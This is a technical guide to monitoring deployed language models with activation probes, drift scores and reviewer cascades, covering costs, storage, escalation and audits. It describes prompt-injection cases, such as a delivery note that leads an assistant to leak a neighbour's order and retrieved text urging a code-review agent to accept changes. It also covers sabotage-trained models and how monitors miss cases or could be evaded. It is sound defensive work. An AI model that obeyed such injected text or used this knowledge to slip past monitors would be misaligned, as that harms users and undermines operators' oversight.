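Methods that use activations can perform well even when the text alone would give equally good results. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes a test that reconstructs the input from the activations and then answers questions from the reconstructed text. On half of one set of tasks, this matched methods that interpret the activations directly, and the input text partly explained the results on the other half. A drift score could likewise be detecting unusual text that a simpler text monitor would also catch.

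### How much the original computation helps

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitor needs the activations from the run that produced the behaviour. They asked four models whether the writers of online forum posts were in the wrong. Each prompt included a hint about what the user thought, and the monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without it.

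The monitor was a small adapter that switched on after the conversation and could use the model's stored internal state for the whole text. Oldfield and colleagues trained one version of it on the original run and others on three altered runs through the same model. One paraphrased the post, another put the whole conversation into a single user message, and the third added a system prompt. Every version had to predict what happened in the original run.

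| Model | Paraphrased | Single message | Added system prompt | Original run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The original run consistently had a higher AUROC than the altered runs, but by at most 0.014 over the best of them. On Gemma-4-12B, its advantage over the two runs that kept the exact wording was small enough to be due to chance. Paraphrasing lowered the AUROC more, by 0.07 to 0.10, but the paraphrased runs still gave AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.91. Most of the monitor's success therefore didn't depend on the original run or its exact wording.

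The original run mattered more in unstable cases, where paraphrasing the post changed the answer the model would have given without a hint. A baseline that used only the model's confidence in its answer had an overall AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96, but its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on these cases than on the rest. The monitor trained on the original run had the highest average AUROC on the unstable cases for all four models.

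In a second task, an agent reviewed proposed code changes, and some of the text it retrieved contained instructions to accept them. On Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was 0.94 for the original run, 0.93 for the best altered run and 0.56 for the confidence baseline. On Gemma-4-12B, the AUROC was 0.82 for the confidence baseline and 0.80 for the monitor, a difference that could be due to chance.

The altered runs still used the same model's activations, so the experiment doesn't show that a monitor could do equally well from text alone. The monitors also learned from labelled examples, which a drift score doesn't use. An operator can compare activations with text by fitting the same drift score to text embeddings from a separate model, then testing both versions on the same planted problems at the same false-positive rate. If the activation version catches no more problems, the operator can use the text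 version, which costs less to run.

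## Compute and storage costs

An activation monitor adds four kinds of overhead: copying activations out of the forward pass (the model's computation on a piece of text), adapting the serving software, computing the score and storing the vectors. The examples below use a model with 7 billion weights, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. For such a model, copying and scoring usually add little overhead, while the storage required can range from almost none to an enormous amount, depending on what the operator keeps.

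### Copying activations out of the model

The model computes its activations anyway, so the monitor only has to copy them before the software overwrites them. Gao measured this step on Qwen2.5-7B, copying activations from one layer. With one request at a time, the forward pass took about 26 milliseconds, and copying added no detectable delay. With eight requests at a time, copying added 0.067% to the forward pass time. The captured activations used 4 to 41 MiB of memory, depending on the length of the text. At 16 bits per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers takes 8,192 bytes, so 4 MiB would hold 512 such vectors and 41 MiB about 5,250.

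These figures exclude the computation done by the probe that reads the activations. Moving activations from the graphics processor (GPU) to the server's main memory can take much longer than copying them within the GPU. For example, over a connection that carries 25 GB per second, moving 41 MiB takes about 1.7 milliseconds, which would lengthen a 26-millisecond forward pass by almost 7% if the model had to wait. Computing the score on the GPU avoids most of this transfer, because only the score has to be moved to main memory.

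### Adapting the serving software

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how engineers recorded one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, for 3 billion tokens. They modified SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, so that the model never had to wait for the recording:

1. The GPU copies each batch of activations into a reserved part of its own memory, and the model carries on.
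2. A separate process waits until that copy is complete, then moves it to main memory.
3. Another process separates the requests, labels each vector with its place in the text, compresses the data and writes them to disk.

A server with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second this way. Ten servers could finish the job in about six hours, compared with nearly a week for a simpler approach on the same hardware.

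Much of the work was labelling the vectors correctly. SGLang splits long prompts into chunks, so activations from one document arrive in several pieces. It also divides the model among eight GPUs, and a copy taken before the GPUs combine their results contains only part of each activation. Goodfire copied the residual stream just after each layer added its MLP output, when the results had been combined.

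Goodfire recorded activations only while the model read existing text, so the engineers could leave out support for CUDA graphs, which are prerecorded sequences of GPU operations. These graphs save the most time during text generation, but they make it harder to switch recording on for some requests and off for others. An operator who wants to monitor responses live has to solve that problem or accept slower generation. The operator must also check the recording code whenever the serving software is updated, because a labelling error could attach one user's activations to another user's request.

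A text monitor avoids this work but may not save computation. An embedding model with 100 million weights takes about 200 million operations per token, about six times as many as a full Mahalanobis score on one layer.

### Computing the score

A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so the example model needs about 14 billion operations per token. This count excludes the computation for attending to earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text.

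Most of the work in a full Mahalanobis score is multiplying the deviation from the mean by the inverse covariance matrix:

2 × 4,096² ≈ 34 million operations

That is 0.24% of the forward pass for one token. Projecting the vector onto 100 principal components takes 2 × 100 × 4,096 ≈ 820,000 operations, and the distance is then a sum of only 100 terms. The table compares several scores, assuming the monitor scores every token.

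| Score | Operations per token | Share of forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 8,192 | 0.00006% |
| Mahalanobis distance with variances only, one layer | 16,000 | 0.0001% |
| Mahalanobis distance in 100 dimensions, one layer | 820,000 | 0.006% |
| Full Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 34 million | 0.24% |
| Full Mahalanobis distance, all 32 layers | 1.1 billion | 7.7% |
| Search for neighbours among 206,000 vectors, one layer | 1.7 billion | 12% |
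| Full Mahalanobis distance with a separate covariance for each of 100 clusters, one layer | 3.4 billion | 24% |

The last row shows another reason to share one covariance matrix among clusters. With a shared matrix, the monitor does the compute-intensive multiplication only once, and comparing the result with 100 means adds only about 1.2 million operations. The neighbour search also has to keep its reference vectors in memory, where 206,000 of them take up 1.7 GB.

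Few monitors need to score every token. Computing a full Mahalanobis score on the last token of a 1,000-token prompt takes about 0.00024% as much computation as processing the prompt. The retailer's specification produces 24 vectors for a typical email. Projecting them onto 256 components takes about 50 million operations, compared with about 15 trillion for the model.

Operation counts can be a poor guide to how much monitoring slows text generation, because the GPU spends much of that time reading weights from memory. The example model's weights take up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight. The inverse covariance matrix for one layer takes up another 34 MB at 16 bits per number, or 67 MB at 32 bits. The GPU reads this matrix once per step for the whole batch, which adds 0.24% to 0.48% to the data it reads.

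A window test costs little because it runs only occasionally. An MMD test on two samples of 1,000 vectors compares about 2 million pairs:

2,000 × 1,999 / 2 × 2 × 4,096 ≈ 16 billion operations

This takes about as much compute as one token's forward pass. The permutations reuse the same table of similarities, so each one needs only about 2 million additions, or about 2 billion for 1,000 permutations.

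The number of operations needed to compare every pair of requests grows with the square of the sample size. Two samples of 50,000, the size the dilution law gave for a problem in 1% of traffic, take about 41 trillion operations, as many as running the model on three requests of 1,000 tokens. Memory becomes a problem first, since a table of 5 billion similarities takes up 20 GB at 32 bits each. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun's method avoids the table by using random sines and cosines. With 1,000 random frequencies, it processes each request once, in about 8 million operations, regardless of the window size.

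Refitting the score also takes little compute, but rerunning the model to get new activations takes much more. Estimating a full covariance matrix from 206,000 vectors takes about 7 trillion operations, the same as running the model on 500 tokens. After an update, the retailer has to replay 35,000 reference requests and 35,000 calibration requests. This is as much text as three and a half days of normal service, at 20,000 single-request conversations a day. Replaying stored responses is faster than generating them because the model can process all the tokens of a known text together.

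### Storing the vectors

Suppose the service handles a million requests a day, each with 1,000 tokens. The table gives the uncompressed storage needed at 16 bits per number. For comparison, it also includes the text itself, at about four bytes per token.

| What the operator keeps | Per day | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 GB | 120 GB |
| One vector per request | 8.2 GB | 246 GB |
| One layer, every token | 8.2 TB | 246 TB |
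| Every layer, every token | 262 TB | 7.9 PB |

Assuming storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping 30 days of data would cost about $5 a month for one vector per request and $157,000 a month for every vector. Goodfire's activations from a single layer of a much larger model took up about 33 TB after compression for 3 billion tokens, equal to three days of this traffic. The retailer's specification produces only about 250 MB a day because it covers fewer requests and stores projected vectors.

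An operator can reduce storage by keeping a sample of the vectors, summarising them or deleting them sooner. It can also keep only the text and recompute the activations when needed. Each choice limits what an investigator can find out later. The storage figures below are for one vector per request.

| Method | Storage | What an investigator can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Random 1% of requests | 82 MB a day | 99% of individual requests |
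| Mean and covariance for each hour | 0.8 GB a day | Any individual request |
| Every vector for seven days | 57 GB in total | Vectors from before the last week |
| Text only | 4 GB a day | Activations altered by a temporary fault in the serving stack |

Sampling works well for estimating how the whole distribution changes, but it can easily miss rare incidents. If an attacker sends 50 requests, a 1% sample has only a 39% chance of including any of them. Sampling requests separately also breaks up conversations, so an investigator can't follow an attack from one message to the next. Sampling whole conversations, or whole accounts for a limited period, preserves the sequence. The operator can also keep every vector with a high drift score, but must store them separately from the random sample, or the sample will no longer represent normal traffic.

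To keep a running summary, the monitor adds each vector to a few totals and then discards it. Hourly totals can later be combined into daily or weekly ones. The totals show whether the mean moved and in which direction, but not which requests moved it. Any breakdown has to be planned in advance. If the retailer keeps one set of totals for all languages, an investigator can't later find out whether only German requests changed. A mean and covariance also can't distinguish two tight clusters from one broad cluster with the same variance. A full covariance matrix has 8.4 million distinct entries, and storing 24 of them a day takes about a tenth as much space as storing the original vectors. Keeping only means and variances reduces this to less than 1 MB a day.

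Short retention preserves full detail about recent events, which suits sudden changes but not slow ones. In the earlier example of a problem that grew by 0.02 standard deviations a day, the monitor with a fixed reference raised its alarm around day 47. With seven days of retention, the operator would by then have deleted the vectors from the first 40 days. The drift scores take up only about 4 MB a day at 32 bits each, so the operator can keep them for years and at least determine when the change began.

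Recomputing activations from stored text is often the least resource-intensive way to investigate. The operator can recover any layer and token, including ones that the monitor never recorded, by running the text through the same weights. This requires keeping the old weights and the exact system prompt, retrieved documents and tool outputs. The results will differ slightly from the original activations because of rounding. If a request went to a wrongly configured server, a replay on a correctly configured one will produce normal activations and hide the fault.

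These methods work better together. The retailer could keep drift scores and daily summaries for a year, the specified vectors for 30 days, and activations from every layer and token for the 20 conversations a day that staff review. At about 288 MB per conversation, the full recordings would use less than 6 GB a day.

### Activations as user data

Nikolaou and colleagues showed that activations can reveal the prompt, so deleting the text but keeping the activations doesn't reliably delete the user's information. Gao recommends access controls and minimal retention for monitoring logs.

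The operator should give stored vectors the same encryption, access rules and deletion dates as the conversations they came from. If a user asks to delete a conversation, the operator has to find and delete its vectors too, so each vector needs a label linking it to that conversation. The label makes the data easier to trace to a person, so the operator should separately store the key that links labels to accounts.

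Projection and averaging remove some information, but neither guarantees privacy. If only one request in an hour is in Spanish, the hourly mean for Spanish is that request's vector. Setting a minimum number of requests or accounts per summary reduces this risk. A reference sample needs the same care as a log, especially if the operator keeps it for years to detect slow drift. Neighbour-based scores and MMD require the individual reference vectors, but Mahalanobis distance requires only their mean and covariance. An operator using Mahalanobis distance can therefore delete the vectors after fitting, but cannot refit or compare them later.

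### Activation monitors and language-model reviewers

The main alternative to an activation monitor is to have another language model read the traffic. Kramár and colleagues note that this could double the cost of a service if the reviewer is as capable as the model it reviews. Their best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining a probe with Flash, and sending Flash only the uncertain cases, produced fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of its cost.

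These figures are for trained probes. Drift scores vary much more in how much computation they need. Counting operations alone, a reviewer model the same size as the example model needs about 17,000 times as much computation as a Mahalanobis score in 100 dimensions, but only about 400 times as much as a full Mahalanobis score on every token of one layer. Operation counts don't measure accuracy, so a drift score that needs little computation may still be a worse choice than a probe if it catches fewer problems or raises more false alarms.

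Text-based monitors can also require a lot of computation even when they aren't language-model reviewers in the usual sense. In three of Gao's four tasks, the monitor that used visible information included three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model. If that model read the whole text separately for each forecast, the three readings would take about six times as much computation as one reading by a 7-billion-parameter model. Gao didn't match the monitors for computation, and points out that an activation score that takes little computation can help choose cases to review even if it adds no accuracy.

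Training can add costs that the price per request doesn't include. Kramár and colleagues found that training probes on long prompts cost more than ten times as much as training on short ones for similar results, because of the time spent moving activations through memory. For the example model, one layer's activations for a prompt of 900,000 tokens take up 7.4 GB, and training a probe usually means reading them many times. Fitting a Mahalanobis score requires reading each reference vector only once, to add it to the totals for the mean and covariance.

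## Reviewing and escalating flagged cases

An alarm from a drift score means only that a request or a window is unusual. Someone has to find out why and decide what to do. In the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, software handles most of the observing and detecting, while investigation and response still depend heavily on people.

### A flagged conversation

Suppose a customer emails the retailer in German about a late parcel. The assistant looks up the order, and the average activation over the order record is far beyond the threshold at layer 13. The monitor raises an alarm and sends the conversation to an automated reviewer, a separate language model.

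The reviewer receives the whole conversation, the system prompt, the order record and the location of the highest score. It must decide whether any of the text was meant to change the assistant's behaviour and whether the assistant complied, and quote the passage that supports each answer. In this case it quotes the delivery note, which the customer wrote when ordering. The note contains an instruction to look up a neighbour's orders, which the assistant followed.

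The same note could mislead the reviewer, so the operator should give the reviewer no tools, clearly mark the conversation as material to be judged, and test the reviewer on injected text before relying on it.

A conversation goes to a person if the reviewer finds a problem or can't decide. In this example, a staff member checks the quoted passage, sees that the reply disclosed a neighbour's delivery date, and calls the security team. The team blocks the account, tells the retailer's privacy officer, and searches other orders for similar notes. Engineers then stop passing delivery notes to the assistant.

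The reviewer closes most flagged cases without escalating them. For example, a customer might have triggered the alarm by pasting in a Latin motto for an engraved watch. Staff should still read a random sample of the closed cases, because the reviewer makes mistakes.

### A flagged window

An alarm on a window comes with no particular conversation to read, so the operator first has to find out where the difference lies. Suppose the MMD² for Tuesday's German emails is 0.0030, when normal values never exceed 0.0006. The retailer could investigate in this order:

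1. Check the recording itself for missing, duplicated or mislabelled vectors.
2. Split the window by its labels, such as the time of day and the software version, and compare each part with the reference.
3. List the releases and configuration changes made shortly before the drift began, and replay stored prompts if the model or serving stack changed.
4. Rank the requests with the witness function, which is highest where the window has the largest excess of requests.
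5. Read the top-ranked requests beside a random sample from the same window.

The random sample shows how common each type of top-ranked case is. Suppose 14 of the top 20 emails are about a recalled kettle, but only 4 of 50 random emails are. Emails about the recall then make up about 8% of the window (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 19%), not the 70% that the ranking alone might suggest.

A flagged window with a harmless explanation may also have another cause. To check, the retailer can remove every email about the recall and repeat the test. It should select these emails by topic rather than by rank, because removing the top-ranked emails would lower the MMD even in a normal window. Suppose MMD² falls to 0.0012, still twice the normal maximum. The emails that now rank highest have no topic in common, but nearly all passed through one server with a newer version of the serving software.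 A replay on that server differs from a replay on the old version by far more than the noise floor. The window therefore contained both a harmless new use and a serving fault.

A fault can also begin outside the model. Naveed and colleagues divide a production system into data preparation, inference, agent tools and planning, serving infrastructure, and the application that uses the answers. None of their sources monitored all five. If order records arrive with half their fields empty, the activations will drift even though the model and its servers are working correctly.

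### Who acts on each finding

According to Naveed and colleagues, how well monitoring works depends on assigned responsibilities and escalation procedures as well as accurate detection. The retailer could agree on the following before the first alarm.

| Finding | Action | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless new use | Close the case and consider the new traffic for the next reference sample | Monitoring team | At the next monthly review |
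| Serving fault | Take the affected servers out of service or roll back the release | Engineer on call | Within an hour |
| Misuse | Stop the action, restrict the account, keep the evidence and search for related cases | Security team | Within minutes if the action is still under way, otherwise the same day |
| Model misbehaviour | Switch off the tool or feature involved, reproduce the behaviour, then roll back or retrain | Engineer on call for the switch-off; head of safety and product owner for the rest | Switch-off within minutes, decision on the model the same day |

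Deadlines for flagged cases depend on how much harm can happen while people deliberate and how easily they can undo a mistake. An engineer can safely pause a tool on weak evidence, because restoring it takes a minute. A customer's account should be permanently closed only after a person confirms the misuse.

Unexplained cases also need someone responsible for them. The team can keep them open for a fixed period, compare them with new alarms, and record them as unexplained if it finds no explanation. Recording them as harmless would raise the monitor's reported false-positive rate without evidence that the alarms were false.

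### The arithmetic of a cascade

The path from score to reviewer to person is a cascade, in which a cheap first stage examines everything and passes a few cases to a more expensive second stage. If a case has to pass both stages to raise a final alarm,

final TPR = TPR₁ × TPR₂

final FPR = FPR₁ × FPR₂

The operator must measure the second-stage rates, TPR₂ and FPR₂, on cases that the first stage has passed on.

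This example reuses the earlier million conversations with 10 real problems, and the same monitor (a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%) is the first stage. The reviewer catches 90% of the problems it reads and wrongly flags 1% of random normal traffic. The table shows what reaches a person.

| | False alarms | Real problems | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 10,000 | 8 | 0.08% |
| Both stages, independent errors | 100 | 7.2 | 6.7% |
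| Both stages, correlated false alarms | 2,000 | 7.2 | 0.36% |

The last row shows what happens if the reviewer wrongly flags 20% of the normal conversations that the first stage passes on. Its FPR across all normal traffic is still 1%, and the correlation between the two stages' false alarms is only about 0.19, but people receive 2,000 false alarms instead of the 100 they would receive if the errors were independent. An operator who tested the reviewer only on random traffic would expect 100. Such correlations are likely because a conversation that gets an unusual score from one detector often gets one from another. For example, a novelist's request for help with a ransom note could raise both scores.

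Correlation between the stages has a different effect on real problems. If the reviewer recognised every problem that the first stage caught, the cascade would detect 8 of the 10 instead of 7.2. It could not detect more than 8, because the reviewer doesn't see the two that the first stage missed.

A cascade, in which a reviewer checks the cases a detector flags, works best with a loose first threshold. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests on Llama-3, the detector MTK caught 17.4% of attacks when the false positive rate (FPR) was limited to 1%, and 74.2% when it was limited to 5%. Suppose a reviewer clears 98% of the normal cases flagged at the looser setting and recognises 90% of the attacks. The cascade then has an FPR of 0.1% and catches 67% of attacks, with a tenth of the false alarms and almost four times the detections of the stricter setting alone.

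The price is more reading for the reviewer:

cost per case = first-stage cost + share passed on × reviewer's cost

The first stage usually costs little. If reading a conversation at the next stage costs as much as serving it, sending 5% of traffic there adds about 5% to the cost of the service.

### Probes as the first stage

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a cascade to find conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Neither is good enough to block users on its own, but the probe needed about a millionth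 of the computation of the large monitors. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using the probe as a first filter with an FPR of 20% to 40%, where it catches many more cases and a false alarm only leads to some extra computation.

One cascade sends the cases with probe scores closest to the median to a language model, then averages the probe's score with the model's. It did better than either the probe or the language model alone using the same amount of compute. Adding a language model weaker than the probe also helped, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

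Choosing cases near the median worked because half the test cases were high-stakes, so the median lay close to the boundary between high-stakes cases and the rest. In live traffic with one problem in 100,000 conversations, the median case is an ordinary request, so an operator would have to send the reviewer cases from much higher in the ranking.

In Google DeepMind's cascade for detecting cyberattack requests, Kramár and colleagues apply two thresholds to a probe's score. The cascade treats prompts that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as harmful, and it sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify. It made fewer errors than Flash alone while sending Flash only 8% of prompts, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has deployed probes based on this work for Gemini users. The probes examine what users send but not the model's responses,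 and Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods don't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

An upper threshold makes sense for a probe, because a very high score is strong evidence of the property the probe was trained to find. It makes little sense for a drift score, because harmless text, such as a page of medieval Icelandic, may lie farther from the reference than any attack. A reviewer therefore needs to check every case flagged for drift.

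Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, monitors both the request and the response. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly digest of safety research, summarises its design. Linear probes read activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and the system averages their scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that a single odd token doesn't trigger an alarm. Training gives most weight to the tokens that look most harmful, so a probe can treat the start of a response as harmless even if the rest is harmful. Removing either the averaging or the weighting roughly tripled the success rate of attacks.

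For the 5.5% of traffic that reaches the second stage, the system combines the probe's score (weighted 0.55) with the score of a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 classifier (weighted 0.45). The combination stopped more attacks than either score alone because their errors were only partly correlated. The second stage upheld fewer than 1% of the cases it received, so the system refused only 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% under the company's earlier safeguard.

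The cascade used a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that read every exchange. Running that same classifier as the second stage, on 5.5% of traffic, would have cut computation only 18-fold, so the actual second stage probably used less computation per exchange too. People hired to attack the systems found fewer serious weaknesses in the cascade (0.005 per thousand queries) than in the single classifier (0.009). In 1,700 hours, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on every forbidden topic.

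All three first stages are probes trained on labelled examples. When a cascade starts with a drift score instead, the second stage is harder because the reviewer has no named property to check and must judge whether anything at all in the conversation is wrong.

### OpenAI's layers and random audits

OpenAI monitors its staff's use of its models in several stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as layer 0, a model-based reviewer as layer 1, an investigative agent as layer 2 and an automated investigation as layer 3, followed by a human response. The probes check every token the model generates, according to *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*. The system also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag.

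The random sample addresses the main weakness of any cascade, which is that later stages never receive what the first stage misses. If the probes flag 1% of activity, the random sample adds another 4.95%, so about five-sixths of what goes to the next stage serves only to check the probes.

A larger audit can rule out a lower rate of missed problems, by the same arithmetic that sets the minimum calibration sample. An operator who reads 3,000 random unflagged cases and finds no problems can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 3,000 unflagged cases, or 0.1%, contain one. An audit of this size would almost certainly reveal a common problem that the monitor misses. If 1% of an agent's runs involved reward hacking that the monitor never flagged, about 30 of the 3,000 cases would show it.

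The same result is weak evidence about rare problems. A bound of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 missed problems per million conversations, and the example above had only 10 problems in total. Lowering the bound to 10 per million would take about 300,000 clean cases. A 5% audit of a million conversations covers roughly 50,000. If a perfect reviewer finds no problems in them, the bound is 60 per million. If the reviewer recognises only half of all problems, the bound doubles to 120 per million.

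When an audit finds problems the monitor missed, reviewers can estimate the monitor's TPR, which they can't otherwise measure on live traffic. Suppose the monitor catches 40 real problems in a month and an audit of 5% of the unflagged traffic finds 2 more. The estimated number of missed problems is 2/0.05 = 40, so the TPR is about 50%. Because this estimate relies on only two missed cases, the true TPR could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 89%.

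Operators can also plant test cases in the traffic and measure how many reach a person and how quickly, since a later stage can discard a case that an earlier one flagged. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks as well as auditing current traffic. Another check is to use evidence that doesn't come from the monitor. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), reasoning models read real conversations and look for signs of failure in how users respond. A customer who writes "that's not what I asked you to do" may point to a problem that left no unusual activation.

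### Linking alarms across conversations

An attacker can split a harmful task among several accounts so that each conversation looks harmless. In 2025, attackers used Claude Code to target thirty organisations, dividing the work into small tasks that looked like routine security checks. Anthropic recognised the operation only by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, reproduced this kind of attack on cybersecurity exercises. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught it only about a fifth as often as earlier attacks. They then built a monitor that remembers what other accounts have done:

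1. A language model gives each new request a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1.
2. The system turns the conversation so far into a text embedding and assigns it to the nearest cluster of earlier conversations, or starts a new cluster.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries and drops exact copies.
4. If the new request scores high, or the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold, a second language model reads the related entries together and decides whether to refuse the request.

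This monitor caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than the standard one and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to try variants of the same prompt from several accounts. Brown and colleagues improved it during two months of attacks by testers who knew exactly how it worked.

Several moderately high scores in a small cluster can justify a closer look even when none of them would on its own. Suppose 1% of normal conversations get a moderately high score. In a cluster of 20 unrelated normal conversations, the chance that at least five do so is about 1.4 in a million. In a cluster of 2,000, about 20 normal conversations would have moderately high scores, give or take 4, so five more from an attacker would barely stand out. This probably helps explain why the monitor's advantage shrank as Brown and colleagues added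 more harmless traffic. Smaller clusters make attacks easier to notice, but clusters that are too small separate the parts of one attack.

The retailer could use drift scores as the suspiciousness scores in step 1, but it would then need to allow for harmless causes that affect many accounts at once. A product recall, for example, also produces a cluster of unusual conversations from unrelated customers, so the last step requires a reviewer to read them.

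### Describing an activation in words

A reviewer who sees nothing odd in a flagged conversation may want to know what the model was computing. The natural language autoencoders that Denamganaï tested describe activations in English. A later issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that agents using such descriptions succeeded in an audit for hidden behaviour without seeing the training data, while agents that saw only the model's outputs failed.

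The descriptions often contain invented details. Broad themes, and claims that recur across several descriptions, are more reliable than specific details. The results also depend on the layer. *AI Safety at the Frontier* recommends treating the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to check independently.

For the German email, an investigator could describe the activations at several tokens of the delivery note and at the same positions in a few ordinary order records. If "following an instruction" appears in the descriptions for most tokens of the flagged note and none from the ordinary records, the investigator has reason to suspect the note. The investigator could then delete the note and rerun the conversation. If the assistant no longer looks up the neighbour's order, the note was the cause, whether or not the descriptions were accurate.

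Describing one activation requires generating hundreds of tokens, so it makes sense only for cases that have already reached an investigator. The retailer would also have to recompute the activations from the stored text, because its monitor keeps only compressed vectors, many of which are averages over several tokens.

### Keeping reviewers attentive

People who read many false alarms in a row may stop reading carefully, as Axelsson expected of security officers. The automated reviewer reduces the number of alarms that staff have to read, and grouping related alarms reduces it further. If one new template causes 300 alarms, staff should receive one case with a count of 300 and a few examples.

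The operator can measure reviewers' attention by mixing known problems into the queue. If the operator plants two cases a day and reviewers recognise 54 of the 60 they see in a month, they catch about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 96%. If this rate falls, the operator has reason to shorten shifts or raise the threshold. Staff should know that the queue contains test cases, and the system has to remove these cases before anyone blocks an account because of them.

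Summaries save time but can hide important evidence. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work related to the company. An automated auditing agent working alone flagged only the model whose sabotage was most blatant. It missed the other two because averages and summaries obscured the incriminating transcripts. A person working with the same agent identified all three within two hours and correctly cleared two normal models by reading the highest-scoring transcripts in full.

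### Limiting who reads what

Review exposes private conversations, and a more thorough audit exposes more of them. SecurityBrief reports that when OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents, the monitor processes the whole conversation, including the model's reasoning, but people see only the interactions that appear problematic. The retailer could apply the same rule to its random audits. A language model would screen the 3,000 unflagged conversations, and staff would read only those it marked as suspicious. The bound on missed problems would then depend on the model's reliability, which staff can test with planted cases.

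For cases that people read, the system can hide names and addresses until a reviewer gives a reason to see them, and record each time someone opens a conversation. Linking accounts needs further limits because it places one customer's messages beside another's. Reviewers usually need only the suspicious passages to judge whether the accounts belong together.

### Using verdicts without distorting the threshold

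Each reviewed case adds a label that the operator can use to improve the monitor. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where a probe would run, half of them high-stakes, significantly improved the probe. With more of these examples, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. Even with 256 real examples, keeping the synthetic training data still helped.

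The calibration sample needs more care because reviewed alarms are not a random sample of traffic. Suppose the retailer has 10,000 normal calibration conversations and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, for an FPR of 0.1%. Staff then review 100 false alarms and add them to the sample as confirmed normal cases. All 100 scored above the old threshold, so the sample now has about 110 scores above it instead of 10. Resetting the threshold to the new tenth-highest score lowers the true FPR to about 0.009%, and the monitor will miss many problems it used to catch.

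Deleting false alarms causes the opposite error. If someone removes the ten highest-scoring conversations because staff judged them uninteresting, the old twentieth-highest score becomes the tenth-highest, and the false positive rate doubles to 0.2%.

The operator can avoid both errors by drawing each new calibration sample at random from all recent traffic, flagged or not, and using reviewers' verdicts only to remove confirmed problems. The sample can come from a random audit if the operator weights the cases correctly. If reviewers read every flagged conversation and a random 5% of the rest, each unflagged conversation they read represents 20 and should count 20 times as much as a flagged one. The new sample must still exclude any conversation used to train a probe or fit a drift score.

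Operators could also train the served model on reviewers' verdicts, for example by penalising whatever reviewers flagged. That could teach the model to evade detection rather than stop the behaviour. *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that neither the Gemini nor the Anthropic study examined whether models learn to evade probes during reinforcement learning. An operator who trains on verdicts should therefore keep some detectors and labelled cases out of training to check whether the behaviour has really become rarer.
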